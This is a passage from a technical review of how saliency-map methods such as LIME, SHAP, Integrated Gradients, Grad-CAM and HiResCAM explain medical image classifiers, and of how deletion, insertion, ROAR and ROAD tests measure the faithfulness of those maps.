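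The problem that is hardest to measure is the effect of the masked images. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that the mixtures of image and baseline in Shapley calculations could be very different from anything in the training data and could cause artefacts. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) raises the same problem with LIME's grey patches and fills the gaps with content from a generative model instead. On a chest film, a generator trained on healthy patients would replace an opacity with healthy lung, which is a sensible way to represent its absence. The attributions would then also depend on this second network and how well it had learned to generate lung tissue.

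Masking may cause more problems with medical images than with photographs. In *MRxaI*, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) point out that a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph and against any background, whereas brain scans almost always have the same position and size. They suspect that a network trained on such uniform images overreacts to masked patches. They ran several methods, mostly with default settings, on a network that detects brain tumours, and compared the highlighted regions with a radiologist's outlines. The average Dice score was 0.16 for LIME, 0.27 for SHAP and 0.33 for Grad-CAM, which needs no masking. These scores fit their suspicion but don't confirm it, because overlap could also be low if the network uses something other than the tumour.

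### A black baseline and a dark disease

Integrated Gradients needs only one decision about absence, the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, $x'_i = 0$ and the formula reduces to

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = x_i \times (\text{average gradient along the path}).$$

A perfectly black pixel therefore gets no attribution, and a nearly black one gets little even if the gradient is steep.

This is about the worst choice for a pneumothorax. Air absorbs few X-rays, so the air around a collapsed lung looks dark on a standard radiograph. Suppose a network has learned this, so that brightening a pixel in the dark area would lower its logit. Suppose also that the average gradients are the same for both baselines, as in a linear model.

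| Pixel | Brightness | Average gradient | Attribution, black baseline | Attribution, grey baseline (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.03 | −10 | −0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rib | 0.80 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

With the black baseline, the rib is highlighted and the pneumothorax pixel gets a small negative value, as if it were evidence against the diagnosis. The grey baseline reverses the order. Both results reflect the network's arithmetic correctly, but the first explains why the film's score differs from that of a black rectangle, and the second why it differs from that of a grey one.

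*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows the same failure in photographs, where the black parts of a killer whale get no highlight. It also gives the medical example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar reading of zero would get no attribution, even though it would be fatal.

Changing the colour only moves the blind spot. A grey baseline misses grey tissue, and software that standardises films may do this without anyone intending it, because a value of zero then stands for average brightness and not for black. The 2020 article also considers several baselines that are not a single colour:

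- The image most distant from the original avoids the blind spot, but it contains so much information about the original that it hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy favours fine detail, since blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours. The smooth interior of a large pneumothorax would therefore get little attribution, and most of it would go to the edge of the lung.
- Random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose the kind of noise.

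Real images can also serve as baselines. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), averaging over baselines drawn from the whole dataset overestimates the background, while a black baseline underestimates darker pixels. The paper proposes drawing baselines from the neighbourhood of the image being explained.

LIME has a similar problem. By default, it hides a superpixel by filling it with its average colour. If the superpixel is uniformly dark, this changes almost nothing, and Garreau and Mardaoui conclude that its attribution could be near zero even if the region matters. They also show experimentally that for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's attributions resemble the sums of Integrated Gradients over each superpixel, so it is not surprising if the two methods make related errors.

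In tests by Arun and colleagues, Smooth IG's maps overlapped poorly with pneumothorax. The baseline can't fully explain this, because the method also came last on pneumonia, which usually appears bright.

An attribution method cannot drop the baseline and still produce attributions that add up to the model's output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a model that returns the same non-zero number for every input. No feature affects the output, so every attribution should be zero, but then the attributions don't add up to the output.

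### Grad-CAM's averaging step

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) trace a flaw in Grad-CAM to the step that averages the gradient over each feature map.

Grad-CAM can highlight a region that lowers the score for a diagnosis, because it averages the gradients across each feature map. For example, a feature map might have two cells that feed directly into the logit, both with an activation of 2. If the gradient of the logit is 1 at the first cell and −0.5 at the second, the first contributes $1 \times 2 = 2$ and the second $-0.5 \times 2 = -1$. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 0.25 and multiplies both activations by it, so both cells get a heat of 0.5. The map therefore shows them as supporting the diagnosis equally, although switching off the second cell would raise the logit by 1.

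HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$L_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. In the example the result is (2, −1), and removing the negative values leaves only the first cell highlighted. Because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map, that map's contribution either keeps its pattern or, if the average is negative, has its sign reversed at every location.

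Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. This layer multiplies each cell of the feature maps by its own weight and adds up the products, so the class score is $S = \sum_{k,i,j} w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b$. The gradient at each cell is that cell's weight, so the HiResCAM map consists of the products that the network adds up. Grad-CAM replaces the weights with their average over each feature map, which the network never uses.

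The problem does not occur in networks that average each feature map before the final layer, such as CheXNet and other DenseNets, standard ResNets and GoogLeNet. Their gradients are already constant across each map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same picture after rescaling. Draelos and Carin had to build variants of a ResNet and a DenseNet without the averaging to compare the methods on photographs. Neither method has the guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers at the end, such as VGG-16.

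Even an exact HiResCAM map shows only which cells of the last feature maps raised the logit. Pixels far outside a cell's block may have influenced that cell's value. If an earlier layer had combined the opacity with the letters, as in model A, a single cell over the lung could hold the result, and the map would not show that the letters were necessary.

The errors can still matter on medical images. For a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans, Draelos and Carin show examples of lung findings where Grad-CAM highlights the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlights the lungs. Draelos and Carin chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often it happens. They also insist that overlap with the right object must never be used to test an explanation.

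Their results on photographs support that rule. One network ended in a single fully connected layer, so HiResCAM was exact for it and Grad-CAM was not. Yet Grad-CAM's maps had an average overlap of 31.8% with the labelled objects, against 29.1% for HiResCAM's. Overlap here is the area shared by the map and the object, divided by the total area they cover together. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also preferred Grad-CAM's, which they found bigger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes.

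### The impossibility theorem

Changing the formula fixes Grad-CAM's problem for some networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that no such change can help SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a large class of questions as long as the methods keep two of their best-known properties.

The questions concern what the model would do if a feature changed a little. Would the output rise or fall? Would it change at all? One of their examples is whether a model uses a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

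1. The method is complete, so the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If a model is just a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
3. The baseline includes values outside the small range that the question is about. A black image satisfies this for any pixel that isn't almost black.
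4. The class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and bend elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Models with a single pixel as input show how the proof works. Let the pixel's brightness $b$ be 0.8 and the baseline 0. With only one feature, every method that satisfies completeness must give the attribution $f(0.8) - f(0)$. The first model is $f(b) = 0.5b$, which gives an attribution of 0.4. The second starts at 0, rises with a slope of 1 until $b = 0.6$ and then falls with a slope of −1, so it also reaches 0.4 at $b = 0.8$. A third could rise from 0 to 0.4 before $b = 0.8$ and stay there. All three have the same attribution, but brightening the pixel slightly raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged.

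Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. For any local behaviour and any attribution, they construct a model that has both. It follows that for any rule a user might apply to the attributions,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the chance that an explanation reports a behaviour the model has, and specificity is the chance that it doesn't report one the model lacks. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, which is already the best possible trade-off.

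The theorem's main limitation is that both figures are worst cases over every model in the class. The theorem proves that, without knowing more about the model, nobody can guarantee a better result than guessing, but it does not show whether training tends to produce networks whose attributions are informative.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that for models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope in between 25% and 50% of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to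 guessing on images.

The results for images are less applicable to radiology than the results for tables are to blood tests. The images were digits, clothing and small photographs, and each feature was one pixel. A radiologist looks at patches, and changing one pixel rarely affects a diagnosis. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments don't show how often it matters for a group the size of an opacity.

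Several things remain possible. The gradient does answer questions about sufficiently tiny changes. If the model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. LIME and Grad-CAM are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, although that is no guarantee that they work. Finally, a user who can run the model can simply try out the changes. For one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues show that $n$ random trials detect a sensitive model with probability

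$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. Here $\delta$ is the size of the change to the feature, $\varepsilon$ the smallest effect worth detecting, and $L$ a limit on how fast the output can change. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, five trials give a probability of 92%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features, and for a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that a probability above 90% takes about 20,000 trials. An engineer who only wants to know what happens when she blanks out the letters needs one.

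### Whether simplification is a defect

The inventors of these methods never claimed to reproduce the network. Lundberg and Lee define an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model", because a complex network is too hard to understand to serve as its own explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise accept that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model. In their 2026 defence, Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point about explanations in general. A table of the network's scores for all $2^{50}$ masks of a film would leave out very little, but it would be too long for anyone to read.

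This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact account, but a weaker answer to the theorem, because a simplification is useful only if it keeps what the user needs. A road map without hills is fine for a driver but poor for a cyclist. The maps of models A and B are little help to an engineer who wants to know how much the letters contribute, because they leave that out. Averaging the gradients in Grad-CAM also doesn't make the map simpler, since HiResCAM doesn't average them and its map has just as many cells.

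Integrated Gradients is easier to defend because it serves a different purpose. It is designed to credit a feature even where the output has levelled off, which makes its attributions useless for predicting the effect of small changes. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that one set of attributions can't serve both purposes. If the output is flat around the image but different at the baseline, a local rule requires every attribution to be zero, while completeness requires them to add up to the difference between the two outputs. The error is then the reader's if she mistakes one kind of attribution for the other, though she can't tell which kind she is looking at from a red patch on a radiograph.

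Recent work has mostly added more impossibility results. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers correlated features in Rudin's Rashomon set, a set of about equally good models. Its result is relevant to images because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. If one model relies more on the first of two correlated features and another relies more on the second, a ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stay the same across the models and order every pair of features. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has verified it. The result challenges claims about "the" features that predict a disease more than it challenges a map of one particular network.

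The negative result from Bilodeau and colleagues requires models that can bend in many places, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. Its remedy is to score groups of features, and to build the groups into the network instead of computing them afterwards. In the two-region example, model A could get a score of 1.0 for the opacity and letters together and 0 for either alone, while model B could get 0.5 for each. But fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so some method has to select the few groups that a radiologist will see.

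## Measuring fidelity by removing parts of the image

The arithmetic of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM shows what each method can lose, but not whether the map of a particular image is wrong. To test a map, researchers usually remove the regions it ranks highest and measure the change in the network's confidence, which should fall quickly if the output depends on those regions. The result depends heavily on how they remove the regions, and there is no obvious way to remove part of a medical image.

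### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the two versions of the test that most researchers now use. For a deletion curve, the program does the following:

1. Rank the pixels or patches of the image from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the first few per cent with a constant value, such as grey, and run the network again.
3. Record the probability of the class that the network originally predicted.
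4. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image is left.
5. Plot the probabilities against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A low area means that the confidence fell early, which counts in the map's favour. Suppose a network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, and removing the film a quarter at a time lowers this to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

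$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{0.9+0.5}{2}+\frac{0.5+0.3}{2}+\frac{0.3+0.2}{2}+\frac{0.2+0.1}{2}\right) = 0.375$$

If the program removes the quarters in random order and the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is 0.55. The regions highlighted by the map therefore mattered more than randomly chosen ones.

The area cannot be interpreted without the random order. Another network might give the same film a probability of 0.5, which falls slowly to 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1. Its area is 0.325, lower than 0.375 simply because it started from a lower confidence. Areas from different networks are therefore not on the same scale, which is a problem when pooling fidelity scores across studies, as a 2025 meta-analysis did for LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM.

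An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the regions in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. If the probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the area is 0.70.

A good map can score well on one curve and poorly on the other. If a film has two opacities and either is enough for the network to predict pneumonia, removing the first hardly lowers the confidence, but restoring the first raises it at once. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps also tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. The paper favors deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it.

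Petsiuk and colleagues filled the missing regions differently in the insertion and deletion tests. They started insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges, because on a plain grey canvas the network might mistake an oval region restored early for a balloon. For deletion, they replaced regions with a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They acknowledged that every filling can introduce false evidence.

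### How much of the fall comes from the blank patches

If the confidence falls when a grey rectangle covers one lung, the cause may be the missing lung or the unfamiliar rectangle.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy can fall when removing pixels makes images unfamiliar to a network. The network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same proportion of pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so the first network had failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

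An artificial example shows how this misleads a test of fidelity. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and ranked the useless features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, removing features in this order soon reduced the accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, the accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone.

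### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They make a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The more accuracy the new network loses, the better the map's score. They tested 18 versions of saliency methods on three collections of photographs, at five levels of removal from 10% to 90%, and trained five networks for every altered dataset. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad did no better than a random choice of pixels, but a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the noisy maps before averaging them did far better.

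ROAR deals with the unfamiliar images, but it tests a different network from the one the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR's results therefore reflect which features of the dataset are informative more than how one model behaves. Consider a pneumonia network that relies on the letters printed by a portable X-ray machine. A faithful method ranks the letters first, so ROAR removes them from every image. The retrained network learns to use the lungs instead and may be just as accurate, which gives the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognise that information can be redundant and recommend testing many levels of removal, since accuracy should drop once every copy of the information is gone. In this example, that would mean removing most of the lungs as well as the letters.

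Another problem is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*). In their example, a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the left in one class and on the right in the other. The retrained network can tell the class from the position of the hole, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the map gets a poor ROAR score.

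The outlines of the removed pixels can reveal an image's class. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network that saw only these outlines reached an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with 85% with the full images.

### More realistic filling

Rong and colleagues tried to make the holes harder to recognise. Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise:

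$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Because the filled images look less strange, ROAD tests the original network without retraining it. Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds on the hardware used in the ROAD paper, compared with about 65 minutes for ROAR.

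ROAD also reduced a contradiction between two ways of running the test. Researchers can remove the most important pixels first and look for a fast fall, or remove the least important first and look for a slow one. With a constant filling and no retraining, the two orders showed almost no agreement in how they ranked eight methods, with a rank correlation of 0.01. With ROAD's filling, the correlation was 0.58. Rong and colleagues suggest that some of the considerable remaining disagreement may be legitimate, since one method may be better at finding important pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

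On a radiograph, filling a removed patch with the average of its neighbours can fail. If the patch lies in the middle of a large opacity, its neighbours are also opaque, so the filling restores the opacity. The network's confidence then stays high even if the network relies on the opacity. Generative models can avoid this by replacing lesions with realistic healthy tissue, and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists medical studies that used them this way. The score then also depends on the generative model.

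A map can score well on both ROAR and ROAD because of its shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random ways of removing half the pixels from photographs of birds. Networks retrained on the altered photographs were 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a single rectangle. The rectangle would therefore score much better as an explanation under ROAR, even though neither way of choosing pixels used any information about a network.

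Blurring a map makes its highlighted pixels clump together in the same way. It can't add information about the network, because the blur is computed from the map alone. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing the maps from its own method brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's.

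Song and colleagues also prove that a map can improve its score while losing all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels, and only the first determines the label. A faithful map ranks first whichever pixel the model uses, so for some models it ranks the second pixel first. A processing step that always ranks the first pixel first makes the maps identical for all models. The processed maps nevertheless score better on ROAR, because removing the first pixel always makes the label unpredictable.

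This affects any comparison between Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth blobs, and methods that score single pixels. A fair control for Grad-CAM would be a random blob of the same size, because scattered random pixels are too easy to beat.

### Seven methods on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested how much the filling matters on medical images. They used 1,022 single-breast scans from the public ODELIA challenge dataset, labelled as no lesion, benign lesion or malignant lesion, and kept 116 of them as the test set. Their network used a vision transformer to process each slice of a scan and a second transformer to combine the slices into one prediction.

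The seven saliency methods were Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, attention rollout, the attention weights of the last layer alone, and three methods that combine attention with gradients (Gradient Attention Rollout, Grad-SAM and GMAR). Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch's pixels with black, with white (both outside the range of values in the test images), or with the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged and blocks the patch inside the transformer, so that no information from it reaches other patches.

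They compared all four only for methods that make a separate map for each class. The table gives the areas under the deletion curves, averaged over the three classes, and uses the better of GMAR's two versions where they differ.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
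| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With attention masking, every method beat the random order, and Grad-CAM beat it by 0.176. With black patches, every method scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random order scored 0.355. Anyone who had run only the black-patch test would have concluded that none of the maps contained useful information about the network.

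Grad-CAM's area hardly changed, from 0.347 to 0.336. Nearly all of the difference comes from the random order, because black patches lowered the confidence wherever they were. A network that gave the same three probabilities for every scan would average 0.33 over the three classes, so areas of about 0.35 suggest that a few black patches stopped the network from responding to the scan at all.

Black patches make the methods look similar to random removal, as Poolpol and colleagues conclude. They conclude the same about white patches, but Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.077 there, and the two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

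They also stress that the ranking of the methods depends on the filling. The evidence for this is weaker, since the two leading methods swap places by margins of 0.001 to 0.010, well within the confidence intervals. The study also reports GMAR's area under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, which is another reason not to rely on small differences. The gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is larger, at 0.081 under attention masking. HiResCAM was meant to correct Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients, but the proof that it is exact doesn't cover a network of this design, so the result doesn't contradict the proof.

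Attention masking works only for transformers, so a hospital with a convolutional network like CheXNet can't use it. A scan with half its patches blocked may also be unfamiliar input for a network trained only on complete scans, although the damage is evidently smaller.

The network's accuracy was only 0.57. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should be as faithful to a poor model as to a good one, though they accept that a stronger network might produce a different ranking. Their argument is right in principle, but when a network's confidence is often low, it has less far to fall, so good and bad maps can differ less.

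A deletion curve follows the confidence in a single class, which favours methods that make a map for that class. Attention rollout produces the same map whatever the class, and its area under the curve was 0.413. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the maps of the other methods over the three classes. Grad-CAM's area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from making its map for the class that the test measures. The comparison is imperfect because they also changed how the averaged maps treat negative gradients.

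### Other transformers, other rankings

Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the strongest class-specific methods on breast MRI. Poolpol and colleagues call this consistent with *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025), but that study tested only those two methods, so it can't show that they are better than any others.

Barekatain and Glocker trained four transformers to recognise eight types of blood cell and to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. Their areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better, do not support their conclusion that Grad-CAM consistently outperforms Gradient Attention Rollout.

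| Network | Blood cells: Grad-CAM | Blood cells: Rollout | Ultrasound: Grad-CAM | Ultrasound: Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

Rollout scores better for ViT and Swin on both datasets, or four of the eight comparisons. Grad-CAM does better on insertion, with six wins, one tie and one loss. Barekatain and Glocker also call DINO the easiest of the four networks to explain, because it has the best areas with Grad-CAM. They give no areas for a random order, so they can't rule out that DINO's confidence drops faster than the others' when any part of the image is missing.

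Results from other fields are also mixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.492 for Grad-CAM on a small transformer, slightly worse than the 0.480 for a random order. Attention rollout did better, at 0.221. On photographs of foot ulcers, *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) found that Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the wounds better, but attention rollout did better on deletion and insertion. The difference in fidelity was statistically significant over 200 images, but small.

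One reason may be that "Grad-CAM" doesn't mean the same thing in all these studies. Its formula uses feature maps, which a transformer doesn't have, so each team has to decide which layer to use, how to turn the patches back into a grid and how to combine them. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a similar method to transformers, and found that researchers often don't state these choices.

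A method's rank can depend on the type of network and image, even when one team tests everything with the same software. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, ranked eleven methods on three networks, using everyday photographs and ten sets of medical images. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on the photographs but 7.78 on CT images. SmoothGrad was the best method for ResNet-50 on eye images but came last overall on a vision transformer. These ranks average six measures, including localisation and stability, so they do not measure fidelity alone.

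On their third network, CLIP, occlusion performed best overall. It slides a blank square across the image and records how much the network's confidence falls. Occlusion probably benefits from making its maps in much the same way as the deletion test scores them. The method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with the two curves has the same advantage, because it builds its maps by blacking out random parts of the image.

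### Better localisation without better fidelity

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network whose maps fall on the tumour more often also has more faithful maps. They used 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of brain tumour. They trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another with an added penalty for inconsistent Grad-CAM maps, meaning maps that don't flip or crop when the slice does. Neither network was trained on the tumour outlines. They repeated the comparison with the patients divided in five different ways.

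The penalty improved localisation. The pixel with the highest attribution fell inside the tumour on 36.02% of slices instead of 27.24%, and the share of total attribution inside the tumour rose from 11.17% to 18.01%.

The three fidelity measures gave conflicting results. The insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion area got worse, from 0.36 to 0.41. IROF, which divides the slice into superpixels and removes them in order of their average attribution, was 0.57 for both networks. All these differences are small compared with the variation between the five divisions, and Akter and colleagues don't claim that any of them is more than chance. The overall averages also combine opposite changes, since the insertion area rose from 0.81 to 0.92 for gliomas and fell from 0.96 to 0.90 for meningiomas.

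A researcher who reported only insertion could have claimed that both localisation and fidelity improved, while one who reported only deletion would have claimed a trade-off between them.

Localisation is not a reliable test of fidelity on this dataset, because a faithful map might well highlight areas outside the tumour. Earlier work showed that a network can predict the type of tumour from those areas, because the position of the chosen slice and the surrounding anatomy indicate the type. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, although the hottest pixel was inside the tumour on fewer than 13% of slices.

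The study does not show whether the maps became more or less faithful, because it compares two networks rather than two explanation methods on the same network. Removing regions may affect the second network's output differently, regardless of what the map shows. Deletion curves in random order for both networks would have helped separate this difference from a change in the maps' fidelity.

### Lesions in a known place

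Synthetic images avoid some of these difficulties because the researcher decides what is in them. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), written by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration but not a statement of the agency's policy, proposes a scorecard for explanations in medical devices. It tests the scorecard on 150 synthetic mammograms, half with one lesion each. The network had learned to detect lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breasts and made no errors on that task. The test images had lesions of 5 mm, to make detection harder.

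The scorecard has four criteria: consistency under small changes, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness to clinicians. Plausibility means overlap with the lesion, so it is a form of localisation. The trial compared Eigen-CAM, which displays the main pattern in the network's feature maps, with Ablation-CAM, which switches off feature maps one at a time and measures the effect on the output. Ablation-CAM's maps overlapped the lesions better. Covering their highest-ranked region also reduced the network's accuracy, while covering Eigen-CAM's had little effect. This is reasonable evidence that Ablation-CAM was more faithful to this network, as one would expect of a method that measures effects on the output. According to the paper, however, accuracy could also fall for reasons unrelated to how the network reaches its output.

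One of the scorecard's illustrations is questionable because it assigns higher fidelity to a case where covering the top region changed the map considerably but left the prediction the same. By the logic of deletion, that prediction did not need the region. The order of the criteria is a more serious problem, because a method must pass on plausibility before anyone tests its fidelity. The paper itself describes a map that correctly reveals a classifier's use of patient information in the image background. The scorecard could reject the method that exposed this fault because the map looks implausible.

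High overlap on synthetic images still measures only localisation, although the lesion's outline is more accurate than one a radiologist could draw. The network might be responding to a change in the surrounding tissue, or to only one edge of the lesion.

The main advantage of synthetic images is that the software can produce the same breast with and without the lesion, so researchers can measure the lesion's effect without having to fill in a removed region. Suppose the network's logit is 2.0 with the lesion and 0.4 without it, so the lesion contributes 1.6. Suppose also that a black patch over the lesion lowers the logit to −0.9, an apparent effect of 2.9. If the patch covers the lesion completely, the two images are identical once covered, so the patch must also lower the logit of the lesion-free image from 0.4 to −0.9. The patch itself accounts for 1.3 of the 2.9, nearly half.

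Paired images can prove that a map is wrong. If the lesion changes the logit by 1.6 and the map assigns it almost no importance, the map has missed something that the output depends on. But because paired images test only the features that somebody thought of adding, they can't prove that the rest of the map is right. A result for simulated lesions of one size also may not carry over to real mammograms.

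### What would settle how to measure fidelity

Researchers could also use paired images to choose between the tests. They could add lesions, letters and medical tubes to synthetic films, singly and in combination, and measure how much each contributes to a given network's logit. They could then estimate the same contributions by replacing the added objects with black patches, averaged neighbouring pixels or generated tissue, or, for a transformer, by masking attention. The method whose estimates came closest to the measured contributions would be the best for that network and that kind of image. If the same method were best on several networks, hospitals would have good reason to use it on real films, which have no lesion-free version for comparison.

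The test would also need controls. Scoring a random blob of the same size as the highlighted region would show how much of the score comes from the shape of the map. Blurring each map before scoring it would be another way to check this. HiResCAM's maps would be good ones to blur, since they were less diffuse than Grad-CAM's in the breast MRI study. If blurring them closed the 0.081 gap between the two methods, the gap would be little evidence of which method describes the network better.

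Another approach is to build the removal into the network. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), software generates a mask for a medical image, and the classifier receives only the regions the mask leaves visible, with noise replacing the rest. The classifier can't have used the hidden regions, but this guarantee covers only its prediction from the masked image. To test whether the masks also describe the prediction from the full image, the paper uses deletion and insertion curves. The approach also doesn't help a hospital that has already bought a network.

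Even if the removed region could be filled in perfectly, "without this region" could still mean different things. An engineer who suspects that the network relies on letters the machine printed in the corner can blank the corner and see exactly what the network would do without them. But a radiologist looking at an opacity wants to know what the network would output if the lung were healthy, and she can't learn that by blanking the lung.

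## How maps change when the image barely changes

Deletion curves depend on drastic changes to an image, whereas stability tests use changes that a radiologist would not notice. Even when these small changes leave the prediction the same, the saliency map often changes a great deal, for several reasons that should be considered separately.

Scanner noise, file compression and a different contrast setting can accidentally change the map by altering a radiograph's pixels. An attacker can change it deliberately, using a program that searches possible small changes to the image for one that alters the map but not the prediction. A method that relies on random sampling, such as LIME, can produce two different maps of the same image even when nothing has changed.

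### Two runs on one image

With repeated runs, the network and the image are identical both times, so only the method can be responsible for a difference. The scores of LIME's masked images scatter around its linear fit because the network isn't linear. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each of the default 1,000 masks hides every superpixel with a probability of one half. The standard error of one attribution is then about

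$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.013$$

If two superpixels would get attributions of 0.05 and 0.04 from an unlimited number of masks, LIME with 1,000 masks ranks them in the wrong order in roughly 29% of runs. Using 10,000 masks reduces this to about 4% but takes ten times as much computation.

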